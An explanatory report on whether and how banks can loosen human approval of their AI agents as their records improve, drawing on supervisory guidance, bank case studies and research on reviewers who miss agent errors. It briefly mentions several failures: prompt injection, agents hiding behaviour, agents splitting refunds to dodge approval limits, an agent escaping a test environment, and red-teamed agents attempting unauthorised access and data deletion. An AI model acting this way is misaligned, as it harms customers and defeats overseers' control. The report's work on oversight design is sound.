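# Relaxing human approval of a bank's AI agents as their track record grows

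## What changes when a bank stops approving each action

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. In a bank, it might look up a payment, compare it with the bank's rules, correct a field and send the payment on. Banks that let agents act in their systems usually begin with per-action approval, in which a person must approve each proposed action before it takes effect. After months in which the agent gets most things right, the approvals begin to look like wasted work, and someone has to decide whether to relax them. The bank can move to sampled review, where the agent acts without approval and people check a random share of its actions afterwards. It can also go further, to monitoring only, where the agent still acts without approval and the bank oversees it only through automated alerts and occasional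 audits.

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), most agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The guide also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Removing approval increases autonomy but can leave the action-space unchanged. For example, an agent whose permissions limit refunds to $500 still cannot pay out $5,000 when nobody approves its refunds.

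At BNY, America's oldest bank, AI agents have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft's case study *The making of a frontier firm* reports that there were nearly 140 of them by May 2026, though Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools and so has an interest in making the results look good. One agent repairs cross-border payments. It reads the vendor's address, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. BNY deliberately kept the task that narrow because a misrouted payment at a bank of its kind can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

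Bank of Singapore, a private bank, has an agent system that reads customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. According to IMDA, this output is also only advice until a human reviewer validates it.

### The maker and the checker

Banks required human approval at that last step long before AI. They have long split a transaction between two people, a maker who enters it and a checker who releases it. This is called maker-checker, dual approval or the four-eyes principle. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article for Citi's business customers, starts from the observation that nobody is perfect, however clever or well trained. Dual approval also protects against fraud. If a fraudster fools one employee, a second still looks at the payment before any money leaves the account, as Citi explains elsewhere, and a thief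 with one stolen password cannot withdraw anything alone. Dishonest staff are another risk. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation*, part of that country's rulebook for banks, warns that giving staff conflicting duties without dual control may let them conceal losses, errors or improper acts.

The habit is so well established that software enforces it. Oracle's *Transaction Authorization*, a manual page for a lending system, describes how one user enters a transaction and a different user validates it before the system posts it. Supervisors also look for this separation. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist for US bank examiners, includes an item on whether the people who originate payment orders are separate from the people who approve them.

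Under per-action approval, the agent is the maker and a person is the checker. The usual reasons for having a checker largely still apply. Agents make honest mistakes, and they hold credentials that could be misused. Outsiders can also deceive them, for instance by planting instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Concealment is a less obvious concern because an agent has no bonus to protect, but Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte list agents that hide their behaviour or get round constraints among the risks for banks. When the bank drops approval, the agent both makes and releases the transaction, which combines two roles that the bank's controls keep separate.

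### Four degrees of human involvement

Human oversight can fall anywhere between approving every action and only watching. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of oversight, adapting a scheme from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

| Degree | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can pause the agent or take over its work at any time |
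| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a preset amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing while the agent works, but may audit its actions afterwards |

In IMDA's scheme, "agent proposes, human operates" is per-action approval, which is roughly how BNY's payment agent works. "Agent operates, human observes" covers both sampled review and monitoring only. The scheme does not separate these two, although they differ in how much of the agent's work people look at afterwards, which matters a good deal for a bank.

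The intermediate labels need some care when money is involved. If an agent only makes payments, "agent and human collaborate" means approving every payment, which is hard to distinguish from approving everything. The meaning of "agent operates, human approves" depends on the approval limit the bank sets. With a limit of $500, the agent can issue a $90 refund by itself, but a person must approve a $900 one first.

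So a bank can choose the degree of human approval separately for each action class, rather than for the agent as a whole. An action class is a group of similar actions, such as refunds up to $500, for which the bank loosens or tightens approval together.

### An error found after it takes effect

Suppose the payment agent picks the wrong York. Under per-action approval, a reviewer who notices rejects the proposal, and the bank loses a few minutes. Without approval, the payment goes out. The bank may then learn of the mistake from the unpaid supplier, the receiving bank, or an employee who happens to draw that payment in next week's sample, or it may never find out.

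How much removing human approval matters depends first on whether the bank can undo the action. Settlement on Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", in the FDIC's words. If a payment goes to the wrong place, the bank can ask for the money back but may not get it. A wrong country code in an internal record can be fixed, provided someone corrects it before a payment relies on it.

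The harm from an error also depends on how long it goes unnoticed. A clerk who misunderstands a rule handles a limited number of cases before a colleague spots the mistake, whereas an agent applies the same misunderstanding to every case that fits, at any hour, as fast as the work arrives. The number of wrong actions grows in proportion to both the number per day and the number of days until somebody notices. An error can also affect later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order too much or too little stock. A reviewer at the first step would have had a chance to catch the false figure before it affected any orders.

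A reviewer who checks each action sees both the valid claims the agent refuses and the refunds it gives to customers who aren't entitled to them. Once that review ends, customers whose valid claims the agent refuses will probably complain, but those it overpays have no reason to. The bank will therefore learn very little about overpayments unless it looks for them, which makes complaints a poor substitute for review in the cases where the bank loses money.

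After a bank stops approving each action, its systems can still block a payment over a dollar limit, to a barred country or to a new beneficiary. IMDA prefers such hard limits to written instructions, which the model may fail to follow. But hard limits cannot catch a wrong action that looks ordinary, such as a $180 refund on a dispute that the customer should have lost.

The other qualification is that reviewers never caught everything. Removing approval lets through only the wrong actions that reviewers would have stopped, so its effect depends on their catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they stop. Approval is worth a lot if they stop nearly all of them, but if they approve whatever appears on the screen, the bank was already running the agent more or less unsupervised while paying people to review its actions.

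When a bank stops approving each action, it also learns less about the agent, just when the agent can do more harm. Each approval or rejection is a human judgment of an action. Under sampled review the bank gets these judgments for only a fraction of actions, and under monitoring only it gets hardly any.

### Why banks want to loosen

The obvious reason to stop approving each action is to save staff time, since review time grows in proportion to the number of actions. Goss and colleagues at Deloitte argue that putting a person at every step of an agent's decisions could cancel the efficiency gains the agent was meant to bring. Deloitte has a commercial interest here because it advises banks on such projects, but the growth in review time doesn't depend on its argument.

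Delay is the next one. At BNY, payment validations that used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, according to Microsoft, which gives no separate figure for the human review. The faster the agent becomes, the larger the share of the total time that goes on waiting for a reviewer. BNY's agent for client inquiries can draft an answer to a fund manager in Hong Kong who writes at 2 a.m. New York time, but the answer goes out only when a manager has read it. (Payments bring out an awkward side of this. Banks mostly use Fedwire for large payments that cannot wait, so the payments for which delay hurts most are also payments that nobody can recall.)

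Another reason to relax approval is that reviewers become less careful. People who approve hundreds of correct proposals in a row get tired and start to trust the system too much. IMDA calls this automation bias, notes that it grows when a system has performed reliably, and concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". A long run of correct actions is the best argument for relaxing approval, and it also makes the existing reviews less useful because reviewers have learned to expect nothing wrong. They might do more good by reviewing a smaller number of difficult cases.

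Reviewer fatigue alone does not justify ending approval of each action, though. A bank whose reviewers have stopped paying attention could instead improve the reviews, with shorter queues or clearer approval requests. Approvals from inattentive reviewers are also weak evidence that the agent was right.

### Why some would keep approval

The simplest argument for keeping human approval is that some payments are irreversible. IMDA accepts that people cannot watch everything, but it still recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments. On its view, a bank should drop most approvals but keep the ones for these actions.

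Speed is the second worry. In an opinion piece, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems for banks*, Galletti (2026) points out that an agent can create a weakness by taking an unexpected step towards the goal it was given. Such a weakness may be hard to spot in real time, and the damage can compound while the agent carries on. This is a reason for caution, but a weaker reason for approving each action, because a reviewer who looks at one proposal for half a minute may well miss a problem that is hard to spot in real time.

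Goss and colleagues describe "approval-threshold arbitrage", in which several agents working together drift into a pattern that avoids the approval limit while each step still looks compliant. A crude version would be splitting a $600 refund into two of $300. Someone who approves refunds one at a time could pass both, but an alert that adds up refunds by customer would catch them. Approval works well for stopping a single bad action but rather poorly for detecting patterns, so a bank that keeps approval still needs monitoring.

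Banks remain accountable for the automated systems they deploy, as PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026) stresses, and they need to be able to defend the resulting decisions. Matt Pearce of i2c, a payments technology vendor, expects human review of high-stakes exceptions to last another three to five years. Because his forecast covers only those exceptions, it gives little support to having people approve every small refund until 2030. Human approval also does little for accountability if the person who approved an action cannot explain why it was right.

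Staff may also lose skills over time. IMDA warns that when agents take over routine work, staff may forget how to do it by hand, leaving the bank unable to carry on if the agent fails. Approving proposals keeps people closer to the work than reading a dashboard does, though it gives them less practice than doing the work themselves. A bank that may later want to bring approval back has a practical reason to keep employing people who can judge the cases.

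Much of the disagreement goes away once each side specifies which actions it means. The arguments from cost and fatigue are strongest for actions that are numerous, small and easy to reverse, while the arguments for approval are strongest for rare, large and final ones. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision, and that a bank must also settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A good record is evidence about capability, but a wire transfer is irreversible however good the agent's record is.

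Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorted its internal IT requests along these lines, according to a case study published by IMDA. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The comparison with a bank is limited, because a bank can't count on the customer with the undeserved refund to report the error, as an employee would within minutes of a failed password reset.

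### Two action classes at an invented bank

This section uses an invented bank to illustrate the choice. The bank has one AI agent working in two action classes, and the figures do not come from any real bank.

In class A, the agent handles card disputes. When a customer objects to a charge, the agent reads the claim and the transaction history and recommends whether to refund the money, up to $500. In class B, it repairs payment instructions from corporate clients, much as BNY's agent does. When a field is missing or garbled, the agent proposes a correction, and the payment goes out based on that correction.

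| | Class A: card-dispute refunds up to $500 | Class B: repairs to corporate payment instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 20,000 | 200 |
| Cost of one human review | $4 | $40 |
| Average loss per wrong action | $250 | $50,000 |

At the start, a person approves every action in both classes. The table has no row for how often the agent is wrong, because the bank doesn't know that yet.

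## What banks do now and what supervisors expect

Banks publish a good deal about the AI agents they have launched but very little about removing human approval. Where they do describe the approval step, a person usually still approves the agent's actions.

The source-of-wealth memos at Bank of Singapore and the repaired payments at BNY still need human review. *Why agentic is so hard*, a 2025 article from Evident, which ranks banks on their use of AI, reports that BNY and Capital One keep humans in the loop "at every turn" when they launch agentic tools. Microsoft's account from May 2026 describes the same arrangement at BNY.

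Bank executives gave Evident several reasons for going slowly. One said that the risk team was already busy stopping employees from letting AI too close to sensitive data or clients' money. Another found it hard to understand why agents act as they do, and said that more complex tasks make it harder to monitor an agent and find where it goes wrong. If a bank can't find an agent's mistakes afterwards, monitoring is a poor substitute for having a person review each action beforehand.

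### JPMorgan's plan

In July 2026, JPMorgan Chase commented on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Response to Consultation* suggests that banks set boundaries at which an agent must stop, ask for confirmation or defer to a person. Some actions would be off limits altogether, and others would need human approval or dual authorisation. The boundaries would depend on an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the bank.

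The bank calls human approval an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions. For lower-risk AI systems, it says periodic human review or spot-checking may be enough. One of the world's largest banks has therefore endorsed, on paper, roughly the sampled review that the invented bank is considering for its small refunds.

However, this is advice about what firms should consider, and JPMorgan describes its own controls as a framework it is building for more advanced future agents. It doesn't report moving any of its agents from approval to spot checks, and it doesn't specify what error rate would justify the move or how many actions an agent would have to complete first.

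In JPMorgan's scheme, how closely people watch a system depends on its risk, and a good record plays no obvious part. A bank would watch a refund agent with a clean year behind it as closely as a new one, unless it counted that year when assessing the risk. In its response, JPMorgan does recommend that banks study patterns of approval, modification and override, and recalibrate their oversight where necessary. In principle that could mean less oversight, but both of the patterns it mentions, reviewers who rubber-stamp and reviewers who keep overriding the agent, are signs of trouble.

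The invented bank therefore can't borrow a numerical threshold from JPMorgan. The accounts of BNY and Bank of Singapore are no more help, since they describe where the reviewer sits and not what record would make the reviewer unnecessary. None of the three shows a bank presenting its evidence and then moving an action class from approval to sampled review. (The closest case so far is still Dayos with its IT requests, and Dayos is not a bank.)

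Some banks may have loosened human approval of their AI agents without announcing it. A bank has little to gain from publishing the point at which it stops checking. Supervisors and customers' lawyers could hold the bank to that threshold, and fraudsters could use it to work out which refunds no person checks.

Banks also have long experience with software that acts without approval. The FSB lists high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI in finance, and nobody can approve those trades one at a time. Firms instead rely on other controls, including a switch that shuts the trading down. Banks therefore choose to require approval of each action for particular kinds of work, though they can learn little from trading about an agent that reads a customer's letter and decides whether the customer is owed money.

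### Doubts about the adoption figures

Surveys make banks look further along than these examples suggest. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, a June 2026 news report, 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey reported active adoption of agentic AI. The report breaks this down into 23% who were scaling or transforming their use and 29% who were running pilots, so more than half of the "active" adopters seem to have been still at the pilot stage. The survey also covers the whole financial sector, not only banks, and a firm can adopt an agent without letting it act alone.

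Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, recommend being skeptical of banks' adoption claims, because agentic AI has no clear definition and no clear measure of return. Euromoney's *AI in Banking Best Practices Playbook*, which draws on more than 30 conversations with people implementing AI at banks and with their suppliers, similarly reports a gap between claims of radical innovation and reality, and describes it as widest for agentic AI.

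The loose definition can mislead anyone looking for precedents. Global Finance's *AI In Finance* presents Blue Buddy, an assistant at BBVA Peru, as an example of agentic AI in use. Blue Buddy searches the bank's product manuals, regulations and procedures to answer staff questions. It may do this without anyone's approval, but it doesn't move money or change records, and an employee can ignore a bad answer. A bank could truthfully say that it runs such an agent without human approval, but that would not be a precedent for letting an agent pay refunds.

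A claim that a bank's agents "work autonomously" is of little use until the bank specifies the action. The invented bank would want to know what the agent can change, what happens to a proposal before it takes effect, and how many finished actions a person checks later. Published descriptions of BNY and Bank of Singapore cover the second point reasonably well, but claims about the number of agents don't help with any of the three.

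### Customers' agents

The restrictions on AI agents that made news in the autumn of 2026 applied to third-party agents, the kind a customer might use to log in and pay bills, rather than to the banks' own. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked such agents, following reports of rogue agents gaining unauthorised access to customers' accounts. The banks say they have difficulty telling activity the customer has authorised from activity by an agent that has gone astray.

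Banks that block customers' agents are dealing with a problem of identity. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, told Daly that banks are right to limit access until agents carry verifiable credentials showing who sent them and what they may do. A bank can already identify its own agent, because it issued the login, set the permissions and keeps the logs. But it doesn't know how often that agent is wrong, and blocking outside agents won't help it find out. A bank can sensibly shut out customers' agents while loosening approval for its own.

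### The rules in outline

Financial supervisors have started writing guidance on AI agents, but most of it is recent, voluntary or not yet in effect. The table lists the main texts and shows how each applies to a bank that wants to relax human approval because its agent has performed well. MAS is the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor.

| Text | Status | Relaxing approval because of a good record |
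|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | Silent |
| MAS Guidelines, October 2026 | Supervisory expectations, phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 | Leaves banks to decide how to meet the expectations; may add guidance on agents after 2027 |
| FSB draft, June 2026 | Voluntary | Permits it, and suggests triggers based on performance |
| FSB final guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary | Leaves room for it in lower-risk uses; stricter for higher-risk ones |
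| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Law | Requires effective oversight but not approval of each decision; silent on the record |
| Hong Kong circular on generative AI, 2024 | Supervisory guidance | Expects human control early on; silent on what would end it |
| UK model risk principles, 2023 | Supervisory expectations | Silent |

None of these texts bans the step outright. The FSB's June draft comes closest to addressing it.

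### The United States

In April 2026, US supervisors replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or misused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The OCC's version is the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve's is SR 26-2.

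The three agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also withdrew the old guidance, which dated from 2011, so no current US model risk guidance covers a bank's refund agent. Even for models the new guidance covers, the agencies don't intend to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance.

As a result, a bank may have official guidance on how to validate the program that monitors an AI agent, but none on how to validate the agent itself. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to data, and it excludes simple rule-based software. Suppose the invented bank stops requiring human approval for refunds and instead uses a statistical program to look for unusual ones. That program probably counts as a model, but the agent it monitors doesn't,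 and neither does the rule that blocks refunds over $500.

The exclusion removes one set of expectations, but a bank still has a general duty to manage its risks. FDIC examiners, for example, still look for one party to enter a wire transfer and another to approve it. A bank that let an agent both correct a payment and release it would have to justify that to examiners, whatever the agent's record.

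In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would gather views without changing what banks may do. For now, a US bank that loosens human approval has to make its own case for doing so and be ready to defend it to an examiner who has no specific rule or guidance to compare it with.

### Singapore

Singapore's guidance does apply to agents. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on October 7, 2026. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Each institution should decide how best to meet these expectations given the nature and scale of its AI use.

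The Guidelines take effect in two phases, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. The parts on oversight and risk management systems start on October 7, 2027, and the parts on life-cycle controls and the institution's capabilities follow a year later. The later date probably matters more for human approval, because MAS's November 2025 draft included human oversight in the life-cycle controls, along with testing, monitoring and change management, as Fintech News Singapore reported. MAS wanted those controls to be proportionate to the seriousness of the AI risks.

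Proportionality lets a bank watch small refunds less closely than large payments, but it doesn't specify how much a good record should count. MAS may say more about that, since it plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan. A bank in Singapore that loosens approval in early 2027 would be acting before either phase begins and before that consultation produces any guidance. It would be wise to keep the evidence behind its decision, because it is likely to be questioned about it later.

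Singapore's IMDA advises keeping human approval for payments. IMDA is not the bank supervisor and its advice isn't specific to banks, but a Singapore bank that stopped requiring approval for payments would be going against a government guide.

### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB's guidance is also voluntary, but national supervisors take part in the FSB's work, and others tend to reuse its wording. The FSB published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation on June 10, 2026, and a final version on October 15.

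The June draft describes several forms of human oversight. Under "human-in-the-loop", a person approves every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. Under "human-on-the-loop", people step in periodically or only when necessary. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine inquiries and hands over a customer who sounds frustrated. Under "AI-in-the-loop", people respond to alerts that an AI system raises. The FSB thinks this form may become warranted as firms use AI for more purposes. These three forms correspond roughly to per-action approval, sampled review and monitoring only.

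The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets this part of the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. That interpretation seems fair. The FSB accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring but insists that people and institutions stay accountable for the outcome.

Among the steps for overseeing agents, the FSB's draft lists defining triggers for moving between forms of oversight, "based on performance metrics or user requests". The wording allows oversight to be loosened on the basis of a track record as well as tightened. But the draft's only example, in a footnote, is an agent that passes work to a human when its accuracy falls below a set level. The FSB gives no example of an agent that gains freedom because its accuracy has been high, and no figure for how high it would have to be.

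Elsewhere in the draft, the FSB says a firm might respond to poor test results by adding human oversight or confining the AI to lower-risk work "until concerns abate". This implies that the firm can reduce oversight again when results improve. But the passage describes recovery after a problem, and a bank would be reading it too broadly if it applied it to an agent that has never worked without approval.

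In its draft, the FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, because a firm that looks first can always decide that its results were good enough. The thresholds should separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a significant problem. The invented bank would therefore write down the highest error rate it would accept for refunds before anyone counts the agent's errors.

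The FSB acknowledges that this is harder with agents, and calls assessing their performance an active area of research. An assessor has to consider both whether the agent reached its goal and whether its steps were appropriate. If the payment agent opens a dozen unrelated client files while finding the right country code, the payment is correct, but most banks would still not want that action to count towards a clean record.

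In one case study, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing method. The bank postponed the launch because the model didn't do so consistently in tests and its training data didn't represent the data it would meet in use. The bank is anonymous and the model wasn't an agent, but relaxing human approval of an agent is the same kind of decision, and thresholds for doing so are useful only if the bank is willing to postpone when an agent misses them.

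### The final version and the industry's objections

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other market firms, wanted the FSB to go further towards automation. GFMA (2026) asked it to avoid wording that could seem to require human oversight in all circumstances. It argued that automated controls, alerts and independent testing may work well for "lower-risk and internal productivity use cases" and be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing.

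Although GFMA has an obvious interest in lighter rules, it limited its request for relief to lower-risk and internal uses, which it contrasted in the same letter with uses that are highly material or affect customers. A $90 refund is small for a bank, but it affects a customer, so the invented bank's refunds are a less clear candidate for light treatment under GFMA's categories than their size suggests.

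The FSB, by contrast, calls for more intensive human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses in its final guidance, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB cited feedback on its draft, growing interest in agents and their distinct risks. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

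A risk-based trigger depends largely on what an action could do, while a performance-based trigger depends on how the agent has done so far. Under a purely risk-based trigger, a $5 million transfer would always go to a person, even if the agent had handled the last thousand correctly. A bank might use risk to decide which classes of action are eligible for looser approval, and performance to decide when to loosen it. Because the FSB revised its advice on agents so much, a bank that wants to cite the June wording on performance should first check it against the October text.

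The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan had objected to the phrase in July, preferring to discuss the controls themselves. The FSB now warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

Banks routinely loosen control over employees as their track records grow. A new clerk has every refund checked, then some of them, then hardly any. This works because a person who has decided thousands of refunds correctly has almost certainly understood what a refund is for, and will probably cope with a case that looks a bit different. It's less clear that an agent with the same record has understood the same thing. BNY's performance reviews for its agents may be a practical way to assign responsibility, but it would be a mistake to conclude that an agent's good review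 predicts as much as an employee's.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report in which testers at a large life insurance company looked for weaknesses in AI agents. They found that they could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. If nobody had tried to trick them, the agents might have built an excellent record over a few months of ordinary insurance work without revealing this weakness.

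As DIGIT notes, the FSB's practices aren't binding standards, and smaller firms and lower-risk applications may need less. A bank could ignore them without breaking any law, but it would then have to justify that decision to its supervisor.

### The European Union, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom

The EU has gone beyond guidance with its AI Act, which classes software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. The software's makers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and override or stop it. The degree of oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. These rules don't require a bank to have a person approve each credit score, and the Act doesn't mention a good track record as a reason to reduce oversight. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing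 them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a bank needs to check which date is now in force.

Refunds on disputed card payments and repairs to corporate payment instructions are not credit scoring, so this particular duty would not apply to either of the invented bank's action classes even if the bank operated in Frankfurt.

In a 2024 circular on generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in control of decisions during the early stage of customer-facing applications. This implies a later stage with less human control, but the circular leaves open when the early stage ends and what evidence would end it.

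The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles on model risk in 2023, before banks had agents of this kind. They cover how a bank tests, monitors and governs its models, but set no conditions for letting an agent act without human approval.

### The invented bank's two action classes

The guidance supports keeping human approval for payment repairs (class B). JPMorgan and IMDA both want a person involved before irreversible actions, and these payments are often irreversible. The FSB's June draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a value that each firm sets. Because a wrong repair loses $50,000 on average, it would be hard to set a value that exempted most of these payments. The draft also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

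Keeping human approval there is also cheap. Reviewing 200 repairs a month at $40 each costs the bank $8,000. A single wrong repair that a reviewer would have stopped costs more than six months of reviews.

Refunds (class A) account for most of the review cost, at $80,000 a month for 20,000 reviews at $4 each. The published guidance also leaves the most room to relax approval for refunds, because the amounts are small, a hard limit caps them at $500, and the bank can often correct a refund on an account it runs itself. The main argument against relaxing approval is that each refund affects a customer. Reviewing only a sample would be consistent with JPMorgan's and the FSB's advice if the bank can show that the risk is low.

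To show that, the bank needs to know how often the agent is wrong, and its approval log may not reveal it. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, because the reviewers may be rubber-stamping. But careful reviewers would also approve almost everything from an agent that is nearly always right. If the bank's reviewers approved 19,990 of last month's 20,000 refunds, the bank can't tell from the approvals alone whether the agent is very good or the reviewers have stopped reading.

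## Building a record that shows real errors

An approval shows only that a reviewer didn't object. If the hypothetical bank counts every approved refund as correct, it will miss the mistakes its reviewers let through and underestimate the agent's error rate. It doesn't yet know how many of these mistakes there are.

Most organisations that run agents depend on human verdicts in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

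### How often reviewers miss errors

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

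Anthropic published these figures when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in humans doing poorly. The testers also had nothing at stake, since they worked in a test environment. A bank employee whose name is on the payment would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more worrying, because someone who reviews refunds all day will get beyond 50 proposals fairly early.

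*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) is a smaller study that followed reviewers more closely. Each of 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a bank would learn little by asking its reviewers how sure they are. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

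The same study also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. But a bank's agent may get several hundred proposals right between mistakes, which is plenty of time for any extra care to wear off.

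Doctors also miss errors in AI drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of these, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

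None of this shows that the AI made the physicians worse, since they might have made as many mistakes without it. An older experiment on automation bias does isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's rating, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from 80% to 20%.

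Human reviewers did much better in some studies. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinics, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists spotted most of the false statements in an AI's assessments.

One likely reason for the spread is that some reviewers see errors more often than others. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Someone correcting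 a transcript full of mistakes expects the next one, while a person checking a good refund agent might see one wrong proposal in several hundred. If this explanation is right, the bank's reviewers have the harder job, and it gets harder as the agent improves and its errors become rarer.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments above tested bank staff on card disputes, and their catch rates range from 13.6% to well over half, so the bank has to measure its own catch rate.

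### Reading a low rejection rate

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject something, and warns that a low rate of rejections and edits may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also suggests watching for short response times and for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These are useful reasons to investigate, but a bank can't judge its reviewers by their rejection rate alone, because careful reviewers would also have a low rate if the agent were good.

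A high approval rate is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to say no. The 97% could mean that users approve single actions without reading them, or that nearly all of those actions are harmless (Anthropic thinks most are).

Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user turned that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from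 approving each step to watching for trouble.

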